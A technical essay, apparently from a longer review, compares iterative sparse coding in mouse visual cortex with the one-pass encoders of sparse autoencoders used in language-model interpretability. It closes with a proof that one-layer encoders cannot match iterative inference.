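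Across 518 target neurons and 153,689 pairs of a target and another neuron, stimulating an excitatory neuron suppressed the others on average. Neurons less than 70 micrometers away tended to become more active, suppression peaked at about 110 micrometers, and the two effects balanced beyond 300 micrometers. Stimulation changed another neuron's activity by about 2.1% of its usual trial-to-trial variability, or 5.4% of its average activity. The net fall in population activity was about 0.5%. These effects are small, but the stimulation added only a few spikes to one cell among thousands.

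The result most relevant to sparse inference is that stimulating a neuron suppressed neurons with similar tuning more than neurons with different tuning. This comes from a regression on 64,485 pairs that controlled for distance and for shared fluctuations. Stimulating a neuron while the mouse viewed the neuron's preferred orientation lowered the population's response to that orientation by about 2%. A decoder that estimated the orientation from the other neurons' activity also became about 2% less accurate.

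Chettih and Harvey simulated such competition in a simple network. They gave it a mixture of gratings at 60° and 120°, whose combined input peaked at roughly 70° and 110°. When inhibition was stronger between similarly tuned units, the network recovered responses close to those for the two original gratings, which they describe as explaining away. With equally strong but untuned inhibition, its output resembled a thresholded version of the input. The simulation shows that tuned inhibition can separate mixtures, but they did not show mixtures to the mice.

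Several details depart from the LCA's rule. Similarity in orientation and temporal frequency (how fast the stripes drift) predicted suppression, but similarity in spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are) did not. Under the LCA's rule it should have, because two atoms with very different stripe widths overlap little. The most strongly correlated pairs excited each other. The most strongly anticorrelated pairs showed the greatest suppression, whereas LCA units with negative overlap excite each other.

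These departures are hard to interpret because similar tuning does not guarantee that two neurons' atoms overlap. Two neurons can prefer identical gratings but have receptive fields in different places, or one can respond to light where the other responds to dark. Their atoms may then have an overlap of zero or less. Measurements of individual pairs were also too noisy to compare directly with overlap. The researchers repeated each stimulation 150 to 200 times and estimated that they would need about 2,500 repeats for the signal from one pair to equal the noise.

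### Excitatory connections and interneurons

The suppression is surprising given how V1 neurons are wired. Ko and colleagues (2011) imaged the responses of neurons in mouse V1, then recorded from the same cells in brain slices to see which were connected. Excitatory neurons that preferred the same orientation were connected about twice as often as those that preferred perpendicular orientations. Similar neurons thus tend to excite each other directly, whereas in the LCA they inhibit each other.

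An excitatory neuron can also affect its neighbors indirectly, by activating inhibitory interneurons that suppress them. If this indirect effect is stronger than the direct excitation, stimulating a neuron suppresses similar ones. *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* simulated a circuit whose connections to and from interneurons change with experience. After learning, stimulating one excitatory neuron suppressed similarly tuned ones, as in the mice.

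Interneurons are also necessary because the LCA's coding units inhibit one another directly, which excitatory cells in cortex cannot do. Paiton, in *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm*, acknowledges that the network lacks much of the brain's anatomy. King, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) addressed the lack of inhibitory cells with a spiking model that has separate excitatory and inhibitory populations. Its learning rules use only information available at each synapse, yet it still developed a sparse code and V1-like receptive fields. *Modeling Inhibitory Interneurons in Efficient Sensory Coding Models* adds a separate inhibitory population to a network built on the LCA.

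The three-atom dictionary shows how inhibition can pass through interneurons. One interneuron adds 0.6 times the first unit's output to 0.8 times the second's and inhibits the third unit by the total. Another interneuron copies the third unit's output and inhibits the first unit by 0.6 times that amount and the second by 0.8 times. If the interneurons respond quickly enough, every unit receives the same inhibition as in the LCA. This circuit works only if the interneurons have the right inputs and targets, so inhibition must depend on the features that neurons represent.

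Researchers have since found such a pathway. In the preprint *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025) stimulated groups of excitatory neurons in awake mice and recorded from two types of interneuron. Cells that contain the peptide somatostatin became more active, especially if they preferred the same orientation as the stimulated group. Cells that contain the protein parvalbumin became less active regardless of tuning. Stimulating groups of about eleven somatostatin cells with similar preferences suppressed excitatory neurons with the same preference more than those that preferred the perpendicular orientation.

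Ogando and colleagues also stimulated somatostatin cells while the mice viewed gratings. When the cells' preferred orientation was within 45° of the grating's, a decoder made about 27% smaller errors (p = 0.04). It did not improve when the orientations were further apart. Aligned stimulation also reduced the evidence for orientations 45° away from the grating while preserving the evidence for the correct one. They interpret this as explaining away. The inhibition sharpened the representation in the way that explaining away requires, but each grating had a single orientation and the extra inhibition was artificial. Blocking the somatostatin cells while a mouse views overlapping gratings would test more directly whether they normally separate competing causes.

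### When similar neurons help each other

Stimulating many neurons together can have the opposite effect of stimulating one. Ogando and colleagues stimulated more than 1,000 groups of neurons with shared preferences, in 56 sessions with 15 mice, while the animals looked at a gray screen. They trained a decoder to identify orientation from responses to real gratings, then applied it to the activity of the neurons they had not stimulated. Activating one or two cells made the decoder less likely to output the orientation those cells preferred, while activating 10 to 100 made it more likely to do so.

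The second result is pattern completion, in which part of a familiar activity pattern recruits the rest. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* reports a similar effect for illusory contours, which are edges that people and animals perceive where the image has none. It identifies V1 neurons in mice that respond to these contours and can drive pattern completion when a laser activates them.

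The effect of stimulation depends on where the cells are as well as how many are stimulated. In *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024) stimulated 160 different groups of ten excitatory cells in 13 mice, also without a visual stimulus. The average effect was again suppression, with activity decreasing significantly in 5.6% of the other cells and increasing significantly in 2.3%. Activity rose by 0.044 on the fluorescence scale in cells within 30 micrometers of a stimulated cell and fell by 0.013 in those 50 to 150 micrometers away.

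To study tuning, Oldenburg and colleagues selected groups of neurons that preferred similar orientations. Nearby cells with the same preference became more active and those with a perpendicular preference became less active, the opposite of what competition between similar neurons would produce. Farther away, cells were suppressed regardless of tuning. Tightly clustered groups suppressed their surroundings more than scattered ones. The model that best fitted the data still needed tuned connections from excitatory to inhibitory cells and back, as well as tuned excitation. The tuning results come from only 17 scattered groups in three mice and eight clustered groups in one mouse.

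Contrast can also change the sign of the influence. Kong, Barreto and colleagues studied ferrets, whose V1 neurons, unlike those of mice, form columns of cells with similar preferences. Their 2025 conference abstract, *Single-cell optogenetic perturbations reveal stimulus-dependent network interactions*, reports that nearby neurons with correlated fluctuations amplified each other's responses to low-contrast gratings but mostly suppressed each other at high contrast. Kong's 2026 abstract, *Single-cell perturbations reveal adaptive, stimulus-dependent recurrence in visual cortex*, adds that stimulating inhibitory cells caused the strong suppression that the group's model had predicted. Neither abstract gives sample sizes, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

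A plain LCA does not predict these reversals. If stimulating one unit suppresses a similar one, stimulating ten should suppress it more, and the overlap between atoms does not change with contrast. One possible reply is that the LCA's penalty treats every atom separately, whereas features of natural images tend to occur together. A model that accounts for this co-occurrence could have related features excite one another when the evidence is weak and inhibit one another when it is strong. It would still perform inference, but it would need excitatory connections that the standard sparse coding objective does not provide.

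### Is there enough time?

Signals reach macaque V1 within about 50 milliseconds of an image appearing. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) found that about 150 milliseconds after a photograph appears, human brain activity differs depending on whether the photograph contains an animal. Signals have to pass through several areas in that time, so a neuron in each area has time to fire only a few spikes. Hundreds of iterations before the first response are therefore implausible.

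However, the neurons in a circuit all change continuously and at the same time, rather than in separate iterations, so the relevant unit is the time constant, which Zhu and Rozell put at 10 to 100 milliseconds for real neurons. In the three-atom example with input φ3, within two time constants an LCA starting from zero reconstructs the input almost as well as it ever will. It needs about 22 to silence both wrong units, which would take 220 milliseconds with the fastest neurons and more than two seconds with the slowest. People typically move their eyes three or four times a second, so the image would often change before both units were silent.

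That example is a hard case because the two explanations of the input are almost equally good. Still, if V1 performs iterative inference, many of its codes are probably unfinished.

The simulations by Zhu and Rozell are consistent with this. For moving gratings, they gave their network 25 short time steps per video frame of about 33 milliseconds, so its input kept changing. When they let it settle completely, large gratings silenced an unrealistically high percentage of units. However, with a weaker sparsity penalty and 1,000 time steps, they matched a different set of macaque recordings, in which most cells showed suppression. The comparison therefore does not establish how long real circuits take to settle, or whether they settle on a sparse code.

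### Amortization in the cortex

Cortex may avoid the delay by amortizing inference too. Evolution and visual experience could have trained a fast circuit that maps an image almost directly to a good code. Geadah, Barello and colleagues (2024) built such a model, the sparse-coding variational autoencoder. It keeps the overcomplete linear dictionary and a prior that favors sparse codes, but replaces the repeated updates with a deep feedforward network. For each image patch, this network outputs a probability distribution over codes, so it also represents uncertainty. The model learns to reconstruct images while keeping these distributions close to the prior.

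The researchers report that the feedforward network reproduces important nonlinear properties of early visual neurons. Nonlinear responses therefore do not prove that cortex runs an iterative algorithm. The model's encoder has several layers, so it is more powerful than the one-layer encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder. Even if cortex amortizes inference, a single matrix multiplication and a threshold might not be enough.

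Stimulation experiments rule out a purely feedforward version of this idea. In a purely feedforward network, activating one unit has no effect on others in the same layer. Chettih and Harvey found such effects in layer 2/3, so the circuit there must include recurrent interactions. But these interactions could be part of a brief, trained shortcut, whose connection strengths make typical images easy to encode and don't match the overlap between atoms.

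The two approaches could also work together, as in WARP-LCA, where lateral inhibition refines a quick first guess. A good guess would save most of the time in the three-atom example, because a network that starts near (0, 0, 0.9) has little competition left to resolve. If the cortex works this way, a neuron's earliest spikes should resemble the output of a feedforward encoder, and its selectivity should increase afterward. A delayed increase in selectivity would not be conclusive evidence for this hybrid, since inhibition that passes through an interneuron arrives later whatever its purpose.

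### What rival models also predict

The stimulation experiments show that neurons in layer 2/3 of V1 influence one another, mostly through suppression, and that this influence depends on what they represent. The circuit therefore includes competition, at least in mice. The experiments do not show whether this competition minimizes a sparse coding objective, because several models without that objective produce much of the same behavior.

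Zhu and Rozell note that PC/BC, a version of predictive coding, reproduces most of the surround effects in their study and has highly sparse responses, although its developers designed it for other purposes. Divisive normalization also accounts for some of the effects. In *Identifying properties of pattern completion neurons in a computational model*, stimulating one excitatory neuron in a simulated V1 circuit causes net inhibition, so average suppression alone is not enough to show that a circuit uses a sparse code.

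Stabilized supralinear networks are a particularly strong alternative explanation for the effects of contrast. In these models, each neuron's firing rises faster than its input, and inhibition prevents activity from growing out of control. The network therefore amplifies weak inputs, while strong inputs recruit enough inhibition to suppress responses. Kong and colleagues interpret their ferret data as supporting this prediction. *Characteristics and dynamical signatures of recurrent cortical circuits during context-dependent processing* (2026) fits such networks to the responses of several cell types in mouse V1. In the models that fit well, the type of interneuron that most influences excitatory cells changes with the stimulus and location. In an LCA, by contrast, inhibition follows one fixed rule.

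These networks describe the behavior of a circuit, while sparse coding describes a goal the circuit might serve, so both could be correct. To test whether the circuit serves that goal, researchers would need to measure each neuron's full receptive field, calculate its overlap with its neighbors' fields and check whether the overlap predicts how much the neurons suppress each other. They would also need to show overlapping patterns and check whether the neurons settle on the code that best satisfies the sparse coding objective. The first measurement is difficult because, by Chettih and Harvey's estimate, a single pair would require 2,500 repeats.

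## The one-layer encoder and its thresholds

The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a code in one pass, without the repeated corrections of the locally competitive algorithm (LCA):

z = σ(W(x − b_dec) + b)

For each latent, the matrix W has one row wᵢ and b has one bias (an added constant). Together they give the latent a single number, its pre-activation. The activation function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder rebuilds the input as Φz + b_dec. Because the encoder subtracts b_dec and the decoder adds it back, the code only has to represent how an input differs from a typical one. Some versions skip the subtraction, which doesn't change what the encoder can compute, because adjusting b has the same effect. The examples below set b_dec to zero.

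Since 2023, researchers have changed σ and the training loss several times but have mostly kept the single matrix multiplication.

### Tied weights

The simplest encoder reuses the dictionary, so that W = Φᵀ. Its weights are then tied, and each pre-activation is the raw match plus a bias. Suppose the bias is −λ and σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The code is then

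zᵢ = max(φᵢᵀx − λ, 0)

This is also the first step of the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). When ISTA starts from a code of zero, the remaining error is the whole input, so a step of size 1 applies the threshold λ to the raw matches. A tied ReLU encoder therefore performs one step of iterative inference, without the later steps that could remove false matches.

In the three-atom example, the input φ3 has raw matches of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With a bias of −0.1, the encoder outputs (0.5, 0.7, 0.9), although only the third feature is present. The reconstruction is (1.04, 1.42) instead of (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, the sparse coding objective is 0.499, hardly better than the 0.500 of an all-zero code.

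Halving the weights and the bias gives the first step of ISTA with a step size of 0.5. As in the earlier run, this corrects most of the reconstruction error but removes none of the false matches.

*Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) ties the encoder and decoder weights to halve the number of trainable parameters, and cites Cunningham and colleagues as showing that this reduces performance only slightly.

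### What untied weights add

If the encoder has its own weights, the row wᵢ that a latent uses to detect its feature can point in a different direction from the decoder's atom, tilted away from a competing atom. For example, the row (−1.33, 1) has a match of 1 with φ2 and 0 with φ3, so the input φ3 no longer turns on the second latent. The row (1, −0.75) does the same for the first latent.

The third latent is harder to fix. The row (1.67, 0) has a match of 1 with φ3 and 0 with φ2, but removing the match with φ2 has raised the match with φ1 to 1.67, from 0.6 with tied weights. No row can match φ3 while giving 0 for both φ1 and φ2, because φ3 equals 0.6φ1 + 0.8φ2, so any row that gives 0 for both must also give 0 for φ3.

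In the LCA, the two competitors inhibit the third unit only when they are active, so the unit can handle both. An untied encoder subtracts the same weighted combination of input values regardless of which features are present, so its inhibition is fixed.

With more input dimensions, a row can be perpendicular to more competitors, but large dictionaries still have too many. If inputs have 512 numbers, a row can be exactly perpendicular to at most 511 independent competitors while still responding to its own atom, and a dictionary of 131,072 atoms has far more competitors than that. Training therefore produces a row that works well on average over the training inputs, so frequent and strong competitors affect it more than rare ones.

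### ReLU and shrinkage

The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU and the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder together, while a constraint keeps each atom at length 1. The second term, the L1 penalty, causes the same shrinkage as in the LCA, so the trained encoder underestimates strengths.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate it with a single feature of strength 1. The loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best output is 0.5, even though the SAE could reconstruct the input perfectly. (The sparse coding objective halves the squared error, so there the same λ would shrink the strength by λ instead of λ/2.)

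To measure shrinkage in trained SAEs, they calculated a number γ for each one. Dividing all of an SAE's reconstructions by its γ minimizes the squared error, so a γ below 1 means that the reconstructions are too small. For ReLU SAEs on the attention outputs of layer 20 in Gemma-7B, a language model, shrinkage was worst in the sparsest codes. γ was 0.72 with about 11 active latents per input and 0.90 with about 330. Because γ describes whole reconstructions, individual latents could have larger or smaller errors.

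A second problem with the ReLU is that its bias determines both whether a latent is active and how strong its output is. In the three-atom example, a bias of −0.8 sets both false matches to zero but also reduces the output for φ3 to 0.2. Multiplying the outputs by 5 restores the correct value when φ3 has strength 1, but when φ3 has strength 1.2, the third latent outputs 2.0 instead of 1.2.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a similar case with noise, in which a latent's pre-activation averages 0 (standard deviation 1) when its feature is absent and 2 (standard deviation 0.5) when the feature is present. A ReLU that starts at 0 gives accurate strengths but fires half the time when the feature is absent. Starting it at 1 reduces this to 16% but subtracts 1 from every strength. They present this as an untested toy model, but superposition probably does create such noise, because many overlapping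 features contribute to each match.

During training, a ReLU passes no gradient through a latent that outputs zero, so a latent that stops firing on all inputs can remain dead. In ReLU runs on the residual stream (the main sequence of activations passed between layers) at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, the proportion of live latents ranged from 3% to over 99%. The researchers periodically reinitialized latents that rarely fired, but still found the proportion hard to predict from the settings.

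### Gated encoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed the gated SAE to separate detection from strength. One part of the encoder decides which latents are active, and another estimates their strengths:

z = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The bracket gives 1 for each latent whose gate is positive and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. To save parameters, each row of W_mag is a positive multiple of the corresponding row of W_gate. The paper calls these weights "tied", meaning that the two parts of the encoder are tied to each other, not that the encoder is tied to the decoder.

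An L1 penalty applied only to the gate would not shrink the strengths, but the gate's output jumps from 0 to 1, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The training loss therefore penalizes the positive part of the gate's pre-activations. It also adds a second reconstruction task, in which the input is reconstructed from those same values through a frozen copy of the decoder. Only this task trains the gate to detect useful features. It increases the computation in each training step by about half.

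The method removed almost all shrinkage. For the same attention outputs in Gemma-7B, γ stayed between 0.99 and 1.04. At many of the sites tested, Gated SAEs also needed only about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. The ReLU SAEs in these comparisons had 50% more latents, to offset the extra compute used to train the gated ones.

Correcting the strengths explains only a small part of the improvement. In one test on a one-layer language model, the researchers froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained ReLU SAE and learned new scales and offsets for the strengths. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the gated SAE. The L1 penalty in the training objective had apparently also led to worse directions, which could not be fixed by adjusting the encoder's outputs afterward.

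It is less clear that people find the gated features easier to understand. Raters judged 342 features from two language models without knowing which type of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

### JumpReLU

With the shared weights, a gated encoder is mathematically equivalent to a single layer with a different activation function, the JumpReLU:

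zᵢ = πᵢ if πᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Here πᵢ is the pre-activation of latent i and θᵢ is its learned threshold. The function leaves pre-activations above the threshold unchanged. It matches the LCA's hard threshold, but the encoder applies it only once per input, with no inhibition from active latents.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained this encoder directly with the loss

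‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents, known as L0. Each active latent costs λ regardless of its strength, so the penalty does not cause shrinkage.

This loss is difficult to train on because, for any one input, it changes only when a threshold crosses that input's pre-activation, and then it jumps. Averaged over many inputs, however, the loss changes smoothly. The researchers estimate its slope from the inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. For those inputs, they compare how much the latent reduces the squared error with λ, the penalty for activating it. The threshold goes up if the average reduction is less than λ and down if it is more. The penalty trains only the thresholds, and the other parameters learn from reconstruction alone.

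Competition between latents affects the encoder through its thresholds during training. If other latents already account for most of an input, turning on one more barely reduces the reconstruction error, which raises that latent's threshold. But the threshold reflects an average over many inputs, and after training it stays the same whether or not a competing latent is active.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents reconstructed activations more accurately than gated SAEs with the same number of active latents, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs, described below. Human ratings of 405 features showed no clear difference among the three. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" and note that the main results come from a single language model.

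In the three-atom example with tied weights, no bias and a threshold of 0.9 for every latent, JumpReLU encodes φ3 as exactly (0, 0, 1). This result depends on the strength of the input. At strength 0.8, the matches are 0.48, 0.64 and 0.8, so no latent turns on. At 1.2, they are 0.72, 0.96 and 1.2, so the second latent falsely turns on along with the third.

Separate thresholds help only partly. Raising the second latent's threshold to 1 would stop this false match, but the latent would then not activate for φ2 itself at any strength up to 1.

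### TopK

Gao and colleagues adapted an older method, the k-sparse autoencoder, to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Instead of comparing each pre-activation with a threshold, the encoder keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W(x − b_dec))

Many versions also apply a ReLU so that no strength is negative. The number of active latents is now a setting, so the training loss no longer needs a sparsity penalty. The loss is the reconstruction error, usually with an added term to revive dead latents. Without an L1 penalty, nothing shrinks the strengths, and researchers can compare SAEs at the same sparsity without first searching for a suitable λ.

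TopK is also the first of these activation functions in which one latent's output depends on the others, so it can distinguish inputs that a fixed threshold cannot. The second latent has a raw match of 0.8 both for φ3 at strength 1 and for φ2 at strength 0.8, so a tied ReLU or JumpReLU encoder gives it the same output for both inputs. With k = 1, TopK gives the correct codes, (0, 0, 1) for φ3 and (0, 0.8, 0) for φ2, because the third latent has a larger match than the second latent for φ3 and a smaller one for φ2.

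However, TopK is the winner-take-all rule from the earlier comparison with the LCA, and it has the same weakness of ignoring the overlap between atoms. With k = 2, it therefore adds a false match to the code for φ3. The table shows how the tied encoders and the LCA respond to φ3 at three strengths.

| Method | Strength 0.8 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias −0.1 | (0.38, 0.54, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) | (0.62, 0.86, 1.1) |
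| JumpReLU, threshold 0.9 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.96, 1.2) |
| TopK, k = 1 | (0, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1.2) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (0, 0.64, 0.8) | (0, 0.8, 1) | (0, 0.96, 1.2) |
| LCA, λ = 0.1 | (0, 0, 0.7) | (0, 0, 0.9) | (0, 0, 1.1) |

TopK with k = 1 does better than the LCA here because it has no shrinkage and each input contains exactly one feature. Its advantage disappears when the number of features varies, as in the earlier mixture of φ1 at strength 1 and φ3 at strength 0.5. There, k = 2 selects the right latents but gives them strengths of 1.3 and 1.1, and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.9 makes the same error. Separating detection from strength estimation prevents the penalty from biasing the strengths, but it doesn't remove interference from overlapping atoms.

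Trained encoders would have different weights from these hand-built ones. Training could adjust the scales to reduce the average error, and untied weights could remove some of the interference.

### BatchTopK

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest activations in the batch, so each input has k active latents only on average. Bussmann and colleagues introduced it in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and reported better reconstructions than TopK on Gemma 2 2B at every k they tested. But when they replaced the language model's activations with the reconstructions, k = 16 was the only setting at which BatchTopK harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did.

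In a batch containing φ3 and the mixture from above, the matches are (0.6, 0.8, 1.0) and (1.3, 0.4, 1.1). Keeping the three largest of the six values gives (0, 0, 1) and (1.3, 0, 1.1), which selects the right latents for both inputs. TopK could not do this with a single value of k, because φ3 has one right latent and the mixture has two.

But the code for an input now depends on the rest of the batch. If φ3 shares a batch with 1.5φ1 + 1.5φ2, whose matches are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.1, those matches fill all three places and φ3 gets an empty code. This dependence would be unacceptable when researchers analyze a single input, so after training they replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest surviving activation from each of many batches. The encoder then works as a JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents.

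With this threshold, a latent's output no longer depends on any other latent, though the ranking still influenced the weights during training. Of the encoders described here, only the original TopK compares latents with one another after training.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared BatchTopK's shared threshold with JumpReLU's separately learned ones on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. As the number of active latents increased, the shared threshold fell, as expected, while the separate thresholds rose and varied more from latent to latent. The paper suggests that individual thresholds may help JumpReLU cope better when many latents are active. A single threshold can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

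### Encoders in use in 2026

The ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty is now mainly a historical baseline. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK to avoid the shrinkage that the penalty causes. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) also uses a TopK encoder with a ReLU. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies TopK to vision models and adds two sparsity terms that act on the activations before the TopK selection. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout, with the fixed threshold after training.

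JumpReLU is common in large public collections of SAEs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, citing its slight advantage over gated and TopK SAEs in earlier work and its ability to vary the number of active latents from one input to the next. Google's Gemma Scope also uses JumpReLU, while *Llama Scope* (2024) uses TopK. Vafaii and colleagues compared their iterative model with the one-pass encoders JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

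*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) allows strengths in a gated encoder to be negative, as in classical sparse coding, so that one latent can represent both directions along an atom. The encoder reuses the dictionary, with a learned scale and offset for each latent. In three of six tests on two language models, across the range of sparsity levels compared, this SAE reconstructed at least as well as an ordinary gated SAE with twice as many latents, and had fewer dead latents. However, a latent's two directions rarely had opposite meanings that a person could name, so the gain was mostly a more efficient use of the dictionary.

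## The amortization gap: what a one-layer encoder cannot compute

The amortization gap is the error that would remain if the encoder had the best possible weights. A trained encoder can also give a poor code because its weights are poor, but the gap excludes that error.

To define it, hold the dictionary Φ fixed and write L(x, z) for the sparse coding objective. Let z*(x) be the code that minimizes L for the input x. An encoder f outputs f(x) instead, so its average shortfall is

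Δ(f) = E[L(x, f(x)) − L(x, z*(x))]

where E is the average over inputs. The amortization gap of a family of encoders, such as all one-layer ReLU encoders with K latents, is the lowest value that Δ(f) can reach or approach within that family. If a particular encoder has a larger shortfall than this, the excess comes from its training.

### Errors with other causes

In the three-atom example with λ = 0.1, the tied ReLU encoder with a bias of −0.1 had an objective of 0.499 for the input φ3, while the best code has 0.095. The same architecture can close this gap of 0.404 for φ3 with different weights and a different bias. If we multiply the tied weights by 4.5 and set the bias to −3.6, the pre-activations are −0.9, 0 and 0.9, and the ReLU outputs the best code, (0, 0, 0.9).

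A wrong dictionary can also produce wrong features when there is no amortization gap. Suppose the dictionary contains only φ1 and φ2. They are perpendicular, so a tied ReLU encoder computes the best code for every input. For the input φ3, that code is (0.5, 0.7). Both features are active even though neither is present, because the dictionary doesn't contain φ3.

Finally, the input may not determine the true code, as with φ3 and the identical mixture 0.6φ1 + 0.8φ2.

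O'Neill and colleagues measure the gap against the true codes instead of the objective. They define an encoder as having a gap if it cannot recover codes that an ideal method could. This definition makes sense only when the input determines the true code.

### When a sparse code is unique

Let s be the number of active atoms in a code. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, is zero. A code is the only one with s or fewer active atoms that rebuilds its input if

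s < spark(Φ)/2

If two different codes of this kind gave the same x, subtracting one from the other would give nonzero weights on at most 2s atoms whose weighted sum is zero. This is impossible when 2s is less than the spark.

Any two atoms in the three-atom dictionary are linearly independent, but all three together are dependent, so its spark is 3. This guarantees that a code is unique only if it has one active atom. For example, the earlier mixture of φ1 at strength 1 and φ3 at strength 0.5 also equals 1.3φ1 + 0.4φ2. Both codes have two active atoms, so counting atoms can't distinguish them, but sparse coding still selects the true code because its strengths add up to 1.5 instead of 1.7.

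In M dimensions, any M + 1 atoms are dependent, so the spark is at most M + 1. With 512 dimensions, the guarantee can cover at most 256 active atoms. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, however. Donoho and Elad (2003) gave a weaker test that uses only μ, the largest overlap between two atoms, ignoring sign:

s < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Under this condition the true code is unique, and without noise it also has the smallest sum of absolute strengths. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) includes a small μ in its definition of the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. But even a small μ guarantees a unique code only when few atoms are active. For 131,072 atoms in 512 dimensions, μ is at least 0.044, so the guarantee applies to at most 11 active atoms.

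The restricted isometry property is a third condition. It requires that the dictionary roughly preserve the length of every sparse code:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Φz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2s active atoms. If δ is less than 1, two different codes with s active atoms cannot give the same input. Candès showed in 2008 that if δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, minimizing the sum of absolute strengths recovers the true code from a noiseless input. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Pairs of atoms in the three-atom dictionary give δ = 0.8, yet sparse coding finds each of its atoms when that atom is active alone.

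Random dictionaries usually have this property if M is larger than a constant times s log(K/s). The number of dimensions can therefore be much smaller than the number of atoms if few atoms are active.

### A proof with three atoms

The smallest example shows a limit of one-layer encoders. In it, a latent computes wᵀx + b and is silent when the result is at most θ. The latent should detect φ3 and stay silent when φ1 or φ2 is active alone.

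If the latent is silent for φ1 at every strength c, then wᵀφ1 cannot be positive, because c·wᵀφ1 + b would exceed θ for a large enough c. For the same reason, wᵀφ2 cannot be positive. The bias b also cannot exceed θ, or the latent would respond to very weak inputs. Since φ3 = 0.6φ1 + 0.8φ2,

wᵀφ3 = 0.6wᵀφ1 + 0.8wᵀφ2 ≤ 0

and c·wᵀφ3 + b is at most θ for every c. The latent is therefore silent for φ3 too.

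Replacing the threshold with another function of wᵀx + b does not help. If w has positive matches with both φ1 and φ2, its match with φ3 is also positive, so φ3 produces only values at which the function must already be zero. The same holds if both matches are negative. If they have opposite signs, the function must be zero everywhere.

Iterative inference does not have this problem. For the input cφ3, with c greater than λ, it converges to the code (0, 0, c − λ). The residual is λφ3, whose inner products with the three atoms are 0.6λ, 0.8λ and λ. The code meets the conditions for a minimum because the inner product is exactly λ for the active atom and less than λ for the inactive ones. The same check works for cφ1 and cφ2.

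This proof depends on the range of strengths. The row w = (1, 1) has a match of 1 with φ1 and φ2 and 1.4 with φ3. If all strengths lie between 0.8 and 1.1, then φ1 and φ2 give at most 1.1 and φ3 gives at least 1.12, so a threshold of 1.11 separates them. No row has a higher ratio than 1.4 between its match with φ3 and the larger of its matches with φ1 and φ2. So if the strongest φ1 or φ2 is at least 1.4 times as strong as the weakest φ3, every one-layer threshold encoder makes mistakes.

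TopK with k = 1 escapes this proof, because it compares latents with each other.

### The rank argument for mixtures

Theorem 3.1 of O'Neill and colleagues extends the result to any dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, provided at least two features can be active together. It assumes that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property and that s log(K/s) is at most M, so that an ideal method could recover the codes. Under these conditions, a one-layer encoder must have a non-zero gap.

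The proof uses the K × K matrix WΦ. Its entry in row i and column j is wᵢᵀφⱼ, the response of latent i to atom j before the ReLU. The rank of WΦ, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most M because each input has only M numbers.

First, the encoder has to handle inputs with a single active feature. If that feature is φⱼ at strength 1, latent j must output 1 and the others 0. The diagonal entries of WΦ must therefore be 1, and the rest must be zero or negative so that the ReLU sets them to zero.

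A low rank does not rule this out, because the ReLU can raise the rank. With three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart in two dimensions and tied weights, WΦ has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, so its rank is 2. The ReLU sets the off-diagonal entries to zero, which raises the rank to 3.

If φ1 and φ2 are both active at strength 1, the pre-activation of latent 1 is 1 + w₁ᵀφ2. It must still equal 1, so w₁ᵀφ2 must be zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so all off-diagonal entries of WΦ are zero. WΦ is then the identity matrix, whose rank is K. But the rank of WΦ is at most M, which is less than K, so no such encoder exists.

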